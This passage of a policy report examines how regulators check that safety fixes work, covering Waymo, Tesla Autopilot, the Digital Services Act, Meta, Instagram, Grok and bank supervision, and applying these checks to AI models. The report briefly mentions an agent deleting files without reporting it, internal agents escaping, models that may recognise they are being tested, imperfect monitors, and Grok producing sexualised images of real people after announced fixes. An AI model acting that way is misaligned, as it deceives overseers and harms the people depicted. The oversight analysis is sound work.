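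Even if the records support Waymo, NHTSA could find that the November 2025 remedy was inadequate, because violations continued for months after it. Later changes may have made the cars much safer now. A regulator should keep these two findings separate, because the second depends on changes that the company may never have described in a remedy claim.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its steering, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating whether drivers were paying attention. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) reviews 956 crashes and excludes about half for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 include at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were too weak for a system that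 needs constant supervision.

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 for about two million cars. It changed five things:

- Drivers could choose a setting that makes it clearer when automatic steering has switched off.
- Autopilot monitored attention more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway.
- It also monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
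- Warnings appeared in larger type, and higher on the screen in two models.

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the agency's reasons, which include 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sorts the crashes into the types the agency had found before.

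| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the remedy installed |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver had switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions are almost identical. If the new setting had prevented many crashes caused by accidentally switching off the steering, the share of such crashes should have fallen, unless the other types became rarer too. But twenty crashes are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the proportions don't measure the overall crash rate, which could have fallen equally for all three types.

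NHTSA's test centre also compared the driver warnings before and after the remedy. With the cabin camera obscured, its engineers found no difference in how the sequence of warnings began. This preliminary test covered only one condition, so it doesn't show that the warnings were unchanged when the camera could see the driver. But a driver could easily stop paying attention while the camera is obscured, so a better warning would have been useful there.

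The setting meant to prevent confusion about the steering was off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update. Owners had to find it in a menu, and the test centre found that they could change it while driving. A car with the setting off still counts towards the 98.8% completion rate, so NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars had the setting switched on each week.

Tesla had meanwhile released updates outside the recall to reduce collisions in turn lanes and crashes caused by water on the road, and had adjusted the sensitivity of one of the remedy's features. If crashes later became rarer, these changes would make it hard to tell how much the recall had helped.

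The agency asked for data that would help separate the effects. For each week after the recall, Tesla had to report the miles its cars had driven:

- with Autopilot on and the remedy installed;
- with Autopilot on and no remedy;
- with Autopilot off.

Comparing cars with and without the remedy in the same week removes the effect of the weather and the season. But the group without the remedy shrank quickly, and by the first quarterly report about 90% of the cars had it. Owners who take months to install an update may also drive differently.

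The query's results are not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its entire first response in July 2024. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave the company more time for some answers. NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing report, so the query has apparently been open for more than two and a half years. Another query, on failures after a 2019 recall, took less than six months, according to NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025).

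Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had tried to get away with the smallest possible remedy. The opt-in setting and the unchanged warnings partly support his criticism, though the 20 crashes alone don't prove it.

### Comparing rates before and after

To judge a remedy from incidents, a regulator has to divide them by *exposure*, the number of opportunities the system had to fail:

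incident rate = incidents ÷ exposure

For school buses, the best measure of exposure is how often the cars meet a stopped bus, which NHTSA requested for every Waymo vehicle. Miles driven are easier to obtain, but they include trips at night and on Sundays. Exposure can determine whether a regulator keeps a case open. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* describes an investigation of a feature that brings a parked car to its owner. The feature had 159 minor collisions or similar incidents in millions of uses, a rate below one in 10,000, and NHTSA ended the investigation without a recall.

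Take an invented example in which a fleet passes 19 school buses illegally in the 15 weeks before an update and four in the five weeks after it. If the cars met equally many buses each week, the rate fell from 1.27 to 0.8 a week, or by 37%. That could still be luck. If the update had changed nothing, each of the 23 incidents would have had a 5 in 20 chance, or 25%, of falling in the later period. The number in that period would then follow a binomial distribution:

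chance of four or fewer = sum over k = 0 to 4 of C(23, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75²³⁻ᵏ ≈ 28%

Here C(23, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 23 incidents fall in the later period. A useless update would produce a result at least this good about 28% of the time. This is not the probability that the update was useless. The result also doesn't show that the update failed, since five weeks may be too short to reveal a real improvement. If only one incident had occurred in those five weeks, the figure would have been about 2%.

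The same counts can lead to very different conclusions if exposure changes:

| Bus encounters per week after the update | Change in incidents per encounter | Chance of four or fewer later incidents if the update did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many, because of school holidays | Up 26% | 78% |
| The same number | Down 37% | 28% |
| Twice as many, because the fleet grew | Down 68% | 2% |

Austin's figures are similar to the invented ones. The district recorded five more violations between November 20 and mid-January, which probably included only about five weeks of school. That is roughly one a week, down from 1.5, and chance could easily explain the difference.

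The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, which is often untrue. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes on May 18 probably met similar conditions, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Counting them separately makes the sample look larger than it is, as counting related prompts separately does in a replay test.

Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad run of incidents. If some of that run was bad luck, the rate will probably fall afterwards even if the repair does nothing. A regulator can reduce the risk of crediting the repair for that drop by including the quieter months before the run in its baseline, provided the system had the same fault then. In Waymo's case, the baseline could not start before the August release if that release caused the fault.

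A rate comparison can show that a remedy helped, but to tell whether it removed the cause, regulators need to know why the remaining incidents happened. If even one car again judged that it was in a bus's way after the update, that would show that Waymo had not fixed that fault, even if such cases had become 90% rarer.

Waymo has also compared its cars with human drivers. Its safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, and its safety chief told The Robot Report that its cars had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. These comparisons can help a regulator decide whether the cars may stay on the road, but they don't show whether a fault has been fixed, because a system can be safer than people and still have the fault.

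### Bus cameras and changes in reporting

All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing cars, whether or not a car's software recognises a violation. On January 12, a Waymo remote worker told the car that there were no active signals. A company log based on that answer could have classified the event as lawful, but the bus's equipment did not rely on the worker's answer.

A second source also helps estimate how many incidents the first one misses. Suppose a company's logs contain 20 violations, bus cameras recorded 15, and 10 appear in both. The company found 10 of the 15 that the cameras caught, or two-thirds, so its 20 suggest a true total of about 30:

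estimated total = (found by source A × found by source B) ÷ found by both

The estimate is reliable only if the two sources miss incidents independently. If both tend to miss violations in heavy rain, the true total will be higher than the estimate. Both sources also have to cover the same streets and dates, because the cameras in Austin cannot record what Waymo's cars do in other cities.

Counts also depend on how incidents are reported. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Austin had 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers before the current camera programme and has a little over 7,000 now. Fines may have deterred some drivers, but the district may also have counted passes differently before the programme. Publicity can raise counts, because parents and bus drivers are more likely to report a problem they have heard about.

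Different bodies can also give different totals for the same city and period because they count different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to its defect in the autumn of 2025, while the Austin district counted 19 violations. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* put the district's figure at 20 in early December. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's public summary of its 2026 query lists eight citations from Austin. A regulator that compared the 12 citations with a later count of violations could mistake the change in what was counted for a failed repair.

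Several channels may also report the same incident. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA received 702 crash reports from four kinds of source, but counted 467 crashes after removing duplicates. If one of those sources had stopped reporting after the recall, the number of reports would have dropped even if the number of crashes had not.

### Miles and cameras for an AI model

For an AI model, the simplest equivalent of miles driven is the number of conversations or agent tasks. Hours of operation are a better measure for agents that work alone for long periods, because a ten-hour task gives the agent more chances to fail than a one-minute task. The closest equivalent of meeting a stopped bus is a task that contains the situation in which the model failed before. If the model's fault was publishing results against a user's instructions, the developer should count the tasks in which a user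 forbade publication and the agent could have published.

The developer also has to record which version handled each task, including the model, its standing instructions and the monitors around it. Waymo installed its school-bus update over 12 days, so an incident in that period could have involved either version. AI developers often release changes gradually too, and using a single date for the fix would misclassify some incidents as before or after it. If the developer temporarily restricted the model's access, the regulator should exclude that period from the comparison, as with the freeway ban.

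A record kept by someone other than the developer, on equipment the model cannot alter, is the equivalent of a bus camera. A customer's storage system can log which files an agent deleted, a cloud provider can record connections to the internet, and a website can record an attempted break-in. An independent log would have shown the unreported deletion in Gray Swan's storage test.

Outside records are much less useful for harm that occurs only in conversation, such as dangerous medical advice. Often only the user and the developer see the exchange, and a user who believes the advice has no reason to complain. A regulator could instead have independent reviewers examine a random sample of conversations, with safeguards for privacy.

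Better monitoring can make a successful repair look like a failure. Suppose that before a repair, a developer finds 40 unauthorised actions in two million agent tasks, using a monitor that catches 40% of such actions. After the repair, the developer finds 60 in three million tasks, using a new monitor that catches 80%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions found | 40 | 60 |
| Found per million tasks | 20 | 20 |
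| Estimated actual number per million tasks | 50 | 25 |

The number of detected actions rose by half and their rate did not change, but the actual rate halved. A developer that replaced a good monitor with a worse one could make the rate appear to fall when it had not. The regulator can avoid much of this problem by having the developer run the same monitor on records from before and after the repair, which is possible only if the developer kept the earlier records.

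## Outside audits of platform fixes

Austin's bus cameras gave school officials a record that Waymo did not control. Social media companies keep most of the equivalent records on their own servers, so a regulator checking a fix has to get access to them or test the product directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest platforms pay outside auditors to check them every year. A US settlement instead set a numerical target for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Campaigners, journalists and the UK regulator Ofcom have also tested platforms' fixes from ordinary accounts.

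### How the Digital Services Act checks a mitigation

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must do this every year and before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires their mitigations to be reasonable, proportionate and effective.

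Article 37 adds a yearly audit by an independent organisation, which examines whether the platform has met its duties and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor recommends improvements, and the platform has a month to produce an *audit implementation report* explaining how it will carry them out. The platform can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes an alternative. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules on auditors and their methods.

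Article 40 lets researchers check the platform too. National regulators can approve researchers to receive internal data for studying these risks and how well the mitigations work, and a wider group can use data that is already public. These checks depend on platforms cooperating. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for outsiders to examine properly. The Commission also objected to how X restricted researchers' access to public data.

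Once the Commission has found a breach of these duties, Article 75 puts the platform under enhanced supervision. The platform must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of how the plan is carried out. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, gives an opinion on the plan, and the Commission then decides whether it is sufficient.

X's plan went through this procedure in 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to improve the search function for its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop forbidding them to collect that data automatically. The Board found the changes partially adequate but the audit measures insufficient, so it judged the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway on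 July 16, after clarifying several points for X to consider.

X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and the audit follows. Researchers could test part of this remedy before the audit by applying for data and recording how long X takes and what it refuses.

### What an auditor's opinion covers

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, though the DSA rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor can't have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters it audits, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But a firm that wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid a harsh opinion.

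The company can also influence what the auditor measures. In YouTube's first audit, which covered August 2023 to May 2024, Google's management was responsible for interpreting the law and, where needed, for developing the benchmarks. Benchmarks turn a word like "effective" into something an auditor can check. A company that develops its own can choose one it already meets, such as having a written procedure for reviewing complaints.

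Audit reports are organized by legal obligation, which limits what they show about individual hazards. X (2025) published an 86-page report covering August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, with the auditor's test procedures and a conclusion for each sub-article. X's *Independent Audit* (2024) starts with a form for stating whether the auditor covered every applicable obligation. A positive conclusion under Article 35 means the auditor considered the mitigations good enough to satisfy the law, but it doesn't show how often a particular failure occurred before and after a mitigation.

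The company's own risk assessment can also leave out the hazard. Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. One of them called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. An auditor who only checked how X handled the risks X had listed would have missed Grok.

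A risk can persist from one year to the next even when the company lists it. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta had identified this risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual assessments, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding.

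The Commission lists its evidence as published outside research, internal responses, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It doesn't mention the yearly audits. The list may be incomplete, but an audit showing that Meta's mitigations were weak would have been natural to cite.

The Commission could address the payment problem by choosing the auditors itself and charging the platforms, which already pay it a yearly supervisory fee. That would require a change in the law, and it wouldn't help much if the auditors kept using the platforms' benchmarks. The Commission should therefore set the benchmark first. For a reported failure, it could require the auditor to check whether the company carried out its plan and to measure how often the failure still occurs.

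### Meta's target for housing advertisements

The US Department of Justice used a numerical benchmark in its case against Meta. Facebook advertisers choose an audience, but Meta's algorithms decide who in it sees the advertisement. The department alleged that Meta's system discriminated in housing advertisements, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. In the June 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the act then allowed, and to stop offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics (US Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*).

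Meta also agreed to build a *Variance Reduction System*, which is meant to reduce differences in race, ethnicity and sex between the audience an advertiser targets and the people who receive the ad (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics*, 2023). While an ad runs, the system compares the two groups and adjusts Meta's bids for showing it to particular users.

The settlement measures the difference with a statistic called *Earth Mover's Distance*. This is the smallest share of the actual audience that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. If every move between groups counts equally,

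variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

Suppose the eligible audience for an apartment advertisement is 60% white, 20% Black, 15% Hispanic and 5% Asian, and the people who see it are 70%, 12%, 13% and 5%. The differences are 10, 8, 2 and 0 percentage points. The variance is half their sum, or 10%.

The targets for the end of 2023 required the variance for sex to be no more than 10% in 91.7% of advertisements, and the variance for estimated race and ethnicity to be within the same limit in 81.0%. Meta reported its results every four months, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checked them. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) records that the system passed its first review. In one set of results for the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse calculated that 81.3% of advertisements were within the 10% limit for race and ethnicity,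 and 58.8% were within a stricter limit of 5%. Both figures matched Meta's to one decimal place. Guidehouse later verified that Meta also met the targets for sex and race from May to August 2024.

Meeting the target is better evidence that the Variance Reduction System has an effect than a finding that Meta had installed it. The target covers large numbers of real advertisements, and Meta can miss it. The regulator also doesn't need to know why the algorithm favours one group. The system is a declared control that corrects the algorithm's results while it runs, so that underlying tendency may well remain.

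The exact agreement between Meta and Guidehouse confirms only Meta's arithmetic. Because more detailed records weren't available, Guidehouse worked with data that Meta had already aggregated, supplemented by an artificial dataset representing ten days of advertisements. It therefore couldn't confirm that Meta had recorded every view correctly or estimated users' race accurately.

The target also doesn't apply to advertisements shown fewer than 300 times, and almost a fifth of the rest could exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount.

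Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that Meta could meet the target by "leveling down". Suppose women make up half the eligible audience, but an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women.

| | Men who see it | Women who see it | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Shown to more women | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| Shown to fewer men | 400 | 400 | 0% |

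Both changes produce a perfect score, but with the second, no additional women see the apartment advertisement. A regulator could catch this by also tracking how many people in the disadvantaged group see housing advertisements.

Meta extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, although the settlement covered only housing. Nuclear inspectors would call this addressing the "extent of cause", since the same algorithms could discriminate there too. Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, and no public report appears to show how the system has performed since. The system has an effect only while it keeps running, so its passes in 2023 and 2024 don't show that it works today.

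### Testing Instagram's teen-safety tools

Meta has also announced many safety features for teenagers on Instagram, including Teen Accounts, which have extra restrictions. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, tested these features with researchers at New York University and Northeastern University and with three child-safety groups. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) presents the results.

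The team first listed the safety features Instagram had announced over more than a decade. In March 2025, Béjar set up Teen Accounts and ran tests on them. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at the two universities, worked with him to verify the tests in June and July. Each of Meta's announcements was a remedy claim because it described what a feature should do and an ordinary user could check it.

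The list contained 53 features, and the team evaluated 47. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* (2025) reports that 30 of those (64%) were ineffective and eight (17%) worked as Meta had described. The other nine fell in between. Some of the tools had disappeared. Laura Edelson, a Northeastern professor who oversaw the review, told Daily Sabah that the tests used realistic scenarios and that many of the tools "simply are not working".

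Meta replied that the report misrepresented its work on teen safety (TribLive). The company also called the findings "dangerously speculative" and said its protections reduce unwanted contact and exposure to harmful content (San Antonio Observer).

Meta's claim could be true even if most of the features are broken. A few that work well might prevent most of the harm, and in the 64% figure a minor reminder counts as much as a block on messages from strangers. Only data on what teenagers see and who contacts them could settle this. Meta has that data, and independent researchers could analyse it under Article 40. Until they do, the tests are good evidence against Meta's descriptions of its tools but weaker evidence about the overall risk to teenagers.

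The groups behind the report want stricter laws, and bereaved parents founded two of them, so they may have counted doubtful cases as failures. The academic verification makes this less likely, though Béjar took part in it. Meta could easily rebut individual results by showing that a feature works on a newly created account.

In a follow-up study, researchers applied the same approach to four platforms, checking whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. They report through the Social Science Research Council that 51 of 86 features were broken, missing or buried in settings. On Snapchat, for example, adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction. The check for realistic use would also have caught Tesla's steering setting, which was off by default.

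### Grok after the January restrictions

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give it a photo of a real person and ask it to undress that person. Vergnolle estimates that Grok produced and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X.

X first limited the image tool to paying users. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that this didn't address "the root of the problem" and that the price of a month's subscription would not stop people. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced further measures on January 14 to prevent Grok from undressing real people in images. X blocked Grok from posting sexualised images publicly. It also added restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but did not name them.

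Journalists soon tried the different ways of reaching Grok:

| Way of reaching Grok | Who tested it | Result after the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Reuters | The flood of sexualised images had stopped |
| Grok chatbot | Reuters | Still produced such images on request |
| Grok Imagine, a separate image and video tool | The Guardian | Turned photos of clothed women into videos of them undressing |

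According to LBC, the Guardian's reporters had asked only for bikinis, so the tool went further than they requested. Nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of controlled prompts (Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026)). Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that the chatbot continued producing sexualized images even after reporters warned it that the subjects were vulnerable, would be humiliated, or had not consented, so an assumption of consent does not fully explain its failures. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" and did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

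AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found in January that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people. Most of the user-generated content it analysed showed nudity or sexual activity (Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026)). That proportion alone is weak evidence that the fix failed, because Grok officially offered a "spicy mode" for adult content. The individual tests are stronger evidence because they used the kind of request X said it had blocked.

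The restrictions suppressed the failure where outsiders could most easily see it. A regulator that counted Grok's public posts would have correctly recorded a large improvement in them. The harm probably fell, because a public image can spread much further than one in a private chat. But the chatbot and Grok Imagine were still producing images that X's announced limits ruled out.

### Where the EU and UK cases stand

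On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the question is whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, connects this question to Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. The case was still pending on December 3.

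A separate EU ban on AI tools that create sexualised images of people without their consent has just taken effect. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). The ban leaves open whether X broke the DSA in January. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best response when the Commission could enforce the existing ones more vigorously.

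Ofcom opened its own investigation on January 12. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act covers X as a platform but covers AI chatbots only in part. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom treated xAI as outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. A failure that disappears from X's public posts but persists in a separate xAI tool could therefore fall outside the investigation.

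In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom has not published the results. Its *Transparency notice* (2023, updated August 2026) also announces later checks of several platforms, using accounts "not attributable to Ofcom" where necessary. Such accounts make it harder for a company to treat the regulator differently from other users.

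During the investigation, Ofcom found another fault that, under certain conditions, let users who had not proved their age open pornography on X that should have been blocked. X changed its system immediately, and on October 14 Ofcom decided not to pursue the child-protection part of the case for now. Ofcom made no finding on that part and can return to it if new information appears. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the change but gives no results from a new test.

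The investigation now concentrates on illegal content. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding against X and plans another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's wider dealings with X also show that a company can meet its targets without satisfying the regulator. In May, X agreed to targets for how quickly it reviews reports of hate and terrorist content, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom (2026)). X met the targets in its first report, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removes illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A moderator can review a report on time and still make the wrong decision.

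Ofcom has also asked for more power over suppressed hazards. It can currently ask a court to block a website only while the website is breaking the law. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, proposed to a parliamentary committee that courts should also be able to act when a company has stopped breaking the law, for example by blocking UK users, but could easily start again.

### What each kind of check could detect

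The cases involve checking the company's processes, setting a target for its results, and testing from ordinary accounts. Each method can reveal failures that the others miss.

| Kind of check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Process check (DSA audit) | A skipped risk assessment, too few staff, a control nobody maintains | A control that operates as planned but doesn't reduce harm |
| Outcome target (Meta's housing advertisements) | A change in the failure rate across the service | Harm outside the chosen measure, and errors in the company's data |
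| Ordinary-account test (Instagram, Grok) | A promised safeguard that doesn't work for users | How common the failure is, and why it happens |

A thorough process check in 2025 would have found that X had never assessed Grok, and could have prevented much of the harm from the chatbot. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year. Testers could not have learned this by prompting Grok from an ordinary account.

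After January, an auditor checking only X's process could have confirmed that the company had written a new rule, installed a filter and blocked the public account, and still missed the failures Reuters found. An outcome target limited to public posts would have missed them too. The reporters found them with only ordinary access and a few dozen prompts, but couldn't tell how many people were making such images in private.

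A regulator would do well to start with tests run from ordinary accounts, because they are cheap and show where the failure can still occur. It can then set an outcome target that covers those places and have the auditor check that the company counts failures properly. The auditor's job would be narrower than under the DSA, but a positive opinion would be stronger evidence that the fix worked.

### Applying the checks to AI models

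The method behind *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* would also work well for AI models. Developers publish long documents about their safeguards when they release a model. A regulator could compile every claim that an ordinary user can check, test them, and repeat the tests after each update. As on Instagram, this would expose safeguards that had stopped working or the developer had quietly removed.

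The Grok tests show why the regulator should try every way of accessing a model. Many developers sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, often without the filters and standing instructions in the developer's own app. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) covers research on chatbots and a plan to test several paid AI and search APIs with queries that could produce content harmful to children. If the app refuses a request and the API fulfils it, the safeguard is probably in the software around the model rather than in its weights.

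Tests run through ordinary user accounts can't reach models that developers use only internally, and it was during internal use that OpenAI's agents escaped in July and September. These tests also work only if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

Outcome targets are harder to transfer to AI developers. Meta's system compares two audiences that the company already records for every advertisement. An AI developer would have to define a failure, such as an agent deleting a file it had no permission to delete, and then measure how often it occurs among millions of private tasks. By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks without a single failure. Reviewers would have to examine every task or rely on a monitor whose detection rate they had measured.

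The target would also need a guard against levelling down, because an AI model can eliminate harmful medical advice by refusing every medical question. The regulator should therefore measure how often the model still gives useful answers to legitimate questions, much as a housing regulator would want to know how many people see the advertisements.

The biggest difference is that most conversations with AI models are private. Researchers could see so many of Grok's images because Grok posted them on X. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data that is already public, so a similar rule for AI models would reveal very little.

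The more useful part of Article 40 for AI gives approved researchers access to internal data. They could review a random sample of conversations and agent logs on the developer's premises, provided they drew the sample themselves. Guidehouse had to work with figures Meta had already aggregated, so it could check the calculation but not the records behind it.

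## Closing a finding and treating a repeat

After the tests and audits, the regulator must formally decide whether the finding is resolved. This decision, called the *close-out*, ends the extra scrutiny, so a developer wants it early. It also affects how the regulator treats later failures. If the fault comes back, it may count as a *repeat finding*, a violation that an inspector judges to be the same as, or substantially similar to, an earlier one. US regulators have rules for both decisions, and the rules differ mainly on who checks the repair, how long it must last and how similar two failures must be.

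### Three checks on a bank's repair

When US bank examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a *matter requiring attention* (MRA), a confidential written finding that the bank's board must act on. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. According to its *Bank Supervision Process*, examiners used to close an MRA only after confirming that the bank had made the change, that the change worked, and that it would last. If too little time had passed to judge whether the change would last, the finding stayed open as "pending validation".

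Suppose a bank has been approving loans without checking borrowers' incomes. It installs software that requires proof of income, and an examiner confirms that the software is running. A sample of new loans then shows whether staff are collecting the proof, and another sample six months later shows whether they still do so after a busy season and some staff changes. Similarly, an AI developer would install a monitor, show that it catches the failure in a replay test, and show that it still does so several updates later.

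The OCC has now dropped the third check. Its *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual dated August 27, tells examiners to close an MRA as soon as they confirm that the correction is in place and effective. They must not keep it open to see whether the improvement lasts. If the problem returns and again meets the standard for an MRA, the OCC will hold the bank accountable then.

That standard generally requires a substantive violation of banking law, or an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to. A partial relapse might therefore not meet the standard, and the finding would stay closed. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, finalized a joint rule on MRAs on August 27, effective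 November 2.

The Federal Reserve, which also supervises banks, moved in the same direction in two steps. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told examiners not to keep a finding open to test whether the repair would last, but to monitor the repair after closing the finding. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that passage in April 2026. The new passage tells examiners to issue a new finding, or take stronger action, if a repair doesn't last. It doesn't tell them to monitor closed findings, so it is less clear how they would learn of a relapse.

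Under the changes, a bank that has done the work no longer waits months for a decision, and examiners can spend their time on larger risks. Guynn and Williams also require examiners to describe each deficiency, and what the bank would look like without it, clearly enough for a typical bank employee to understand. The bank then knows in advance what it has to show.

A regulator should also record why it closed each finding. The OCC closes an MRA when the bank has corrected the problem or when changed circumstances mean the practice is no longer a concern. In February 2026 it began reviewing its outstanding MRAs to see whether they fit its new focus on material financial risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). A drop in open findings caused by such a review would not be evidence that banks had fixed anything.

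### What a waiting period adds

The value of waiting depends on how quickly bad repairs fail. If temporary repairs lapse at a constant rate, after an average of *τ* months, then

share of temporary repairs still holding after t months = e^(−t/τ)

Suppose that half of all repairs are permanent and the rest last six months on average.

| Wait before close-out | Temporary repairs still holding | Chance that a repair that has held is permanent |
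|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1 month | 85% | 54% |
| 3 months | 61% | 62% |
| 6 months | 37% | 73% |
| 12 months | 14% | 88% |

Waiting a month before closing a finding is hardly worthwhile, while waiting a year would expose most temporary repairs. Monitoring after an early closure would provide the same evidence, so the Federal Reserve's 2025 approach lost little as long as examiners kept monitoring and could easily reopen a case.

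For AI systems, a failure-free period measured in months can mislead because the number of relevant tasks varies widely. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 relevant tasks in one month without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.01%, while 300 in a year put it at 1%. A regulator could therefore require a minimum number of relevant tasks, and also a minimum period because some failures appear only after an update or a change in how people use the product.

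### A completed plan that left the fault in place

The case of Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, shows what can go wrong when a regulator checks the plan to fix a problem instead of the problem itself. In January 2012 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) issued an MRA about the company's ability to keep critical business functions running after a cyber attack or other disruption. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Failed to Ensure Freddie Mac’s Remedial Plans for a Cybersecurity MRA* (2018) describes what followed.

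Freddie Mac submitted three plans between 2012 and 2014. All three lacked a step to address one of the critical deficiencies in the MRA, but FHFA examiners did not object to the second or third. In August 2015, management attested that it had dealt with the root cause and that its actions would last.

The company's internal auditors were less satisfied. In October they confirmed that management had completed its plan, but warned that the testing was too limited to give reasonable assurance. They deliberately left out the phrase "remediation is complete", which was part of their standard wording for a successful repair.

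FHFA closed the MRA in May 2016 anyway. Its rules at the time required examiners to check whether the company had carried out its plan, and it had. The inspector general concluded that the examiners had followed the rules but that the underlying deficiencies appeared to remain. In 2017 FHFA changed the rules to require examiners to check whether a company had dealt with the underlying deficiency.

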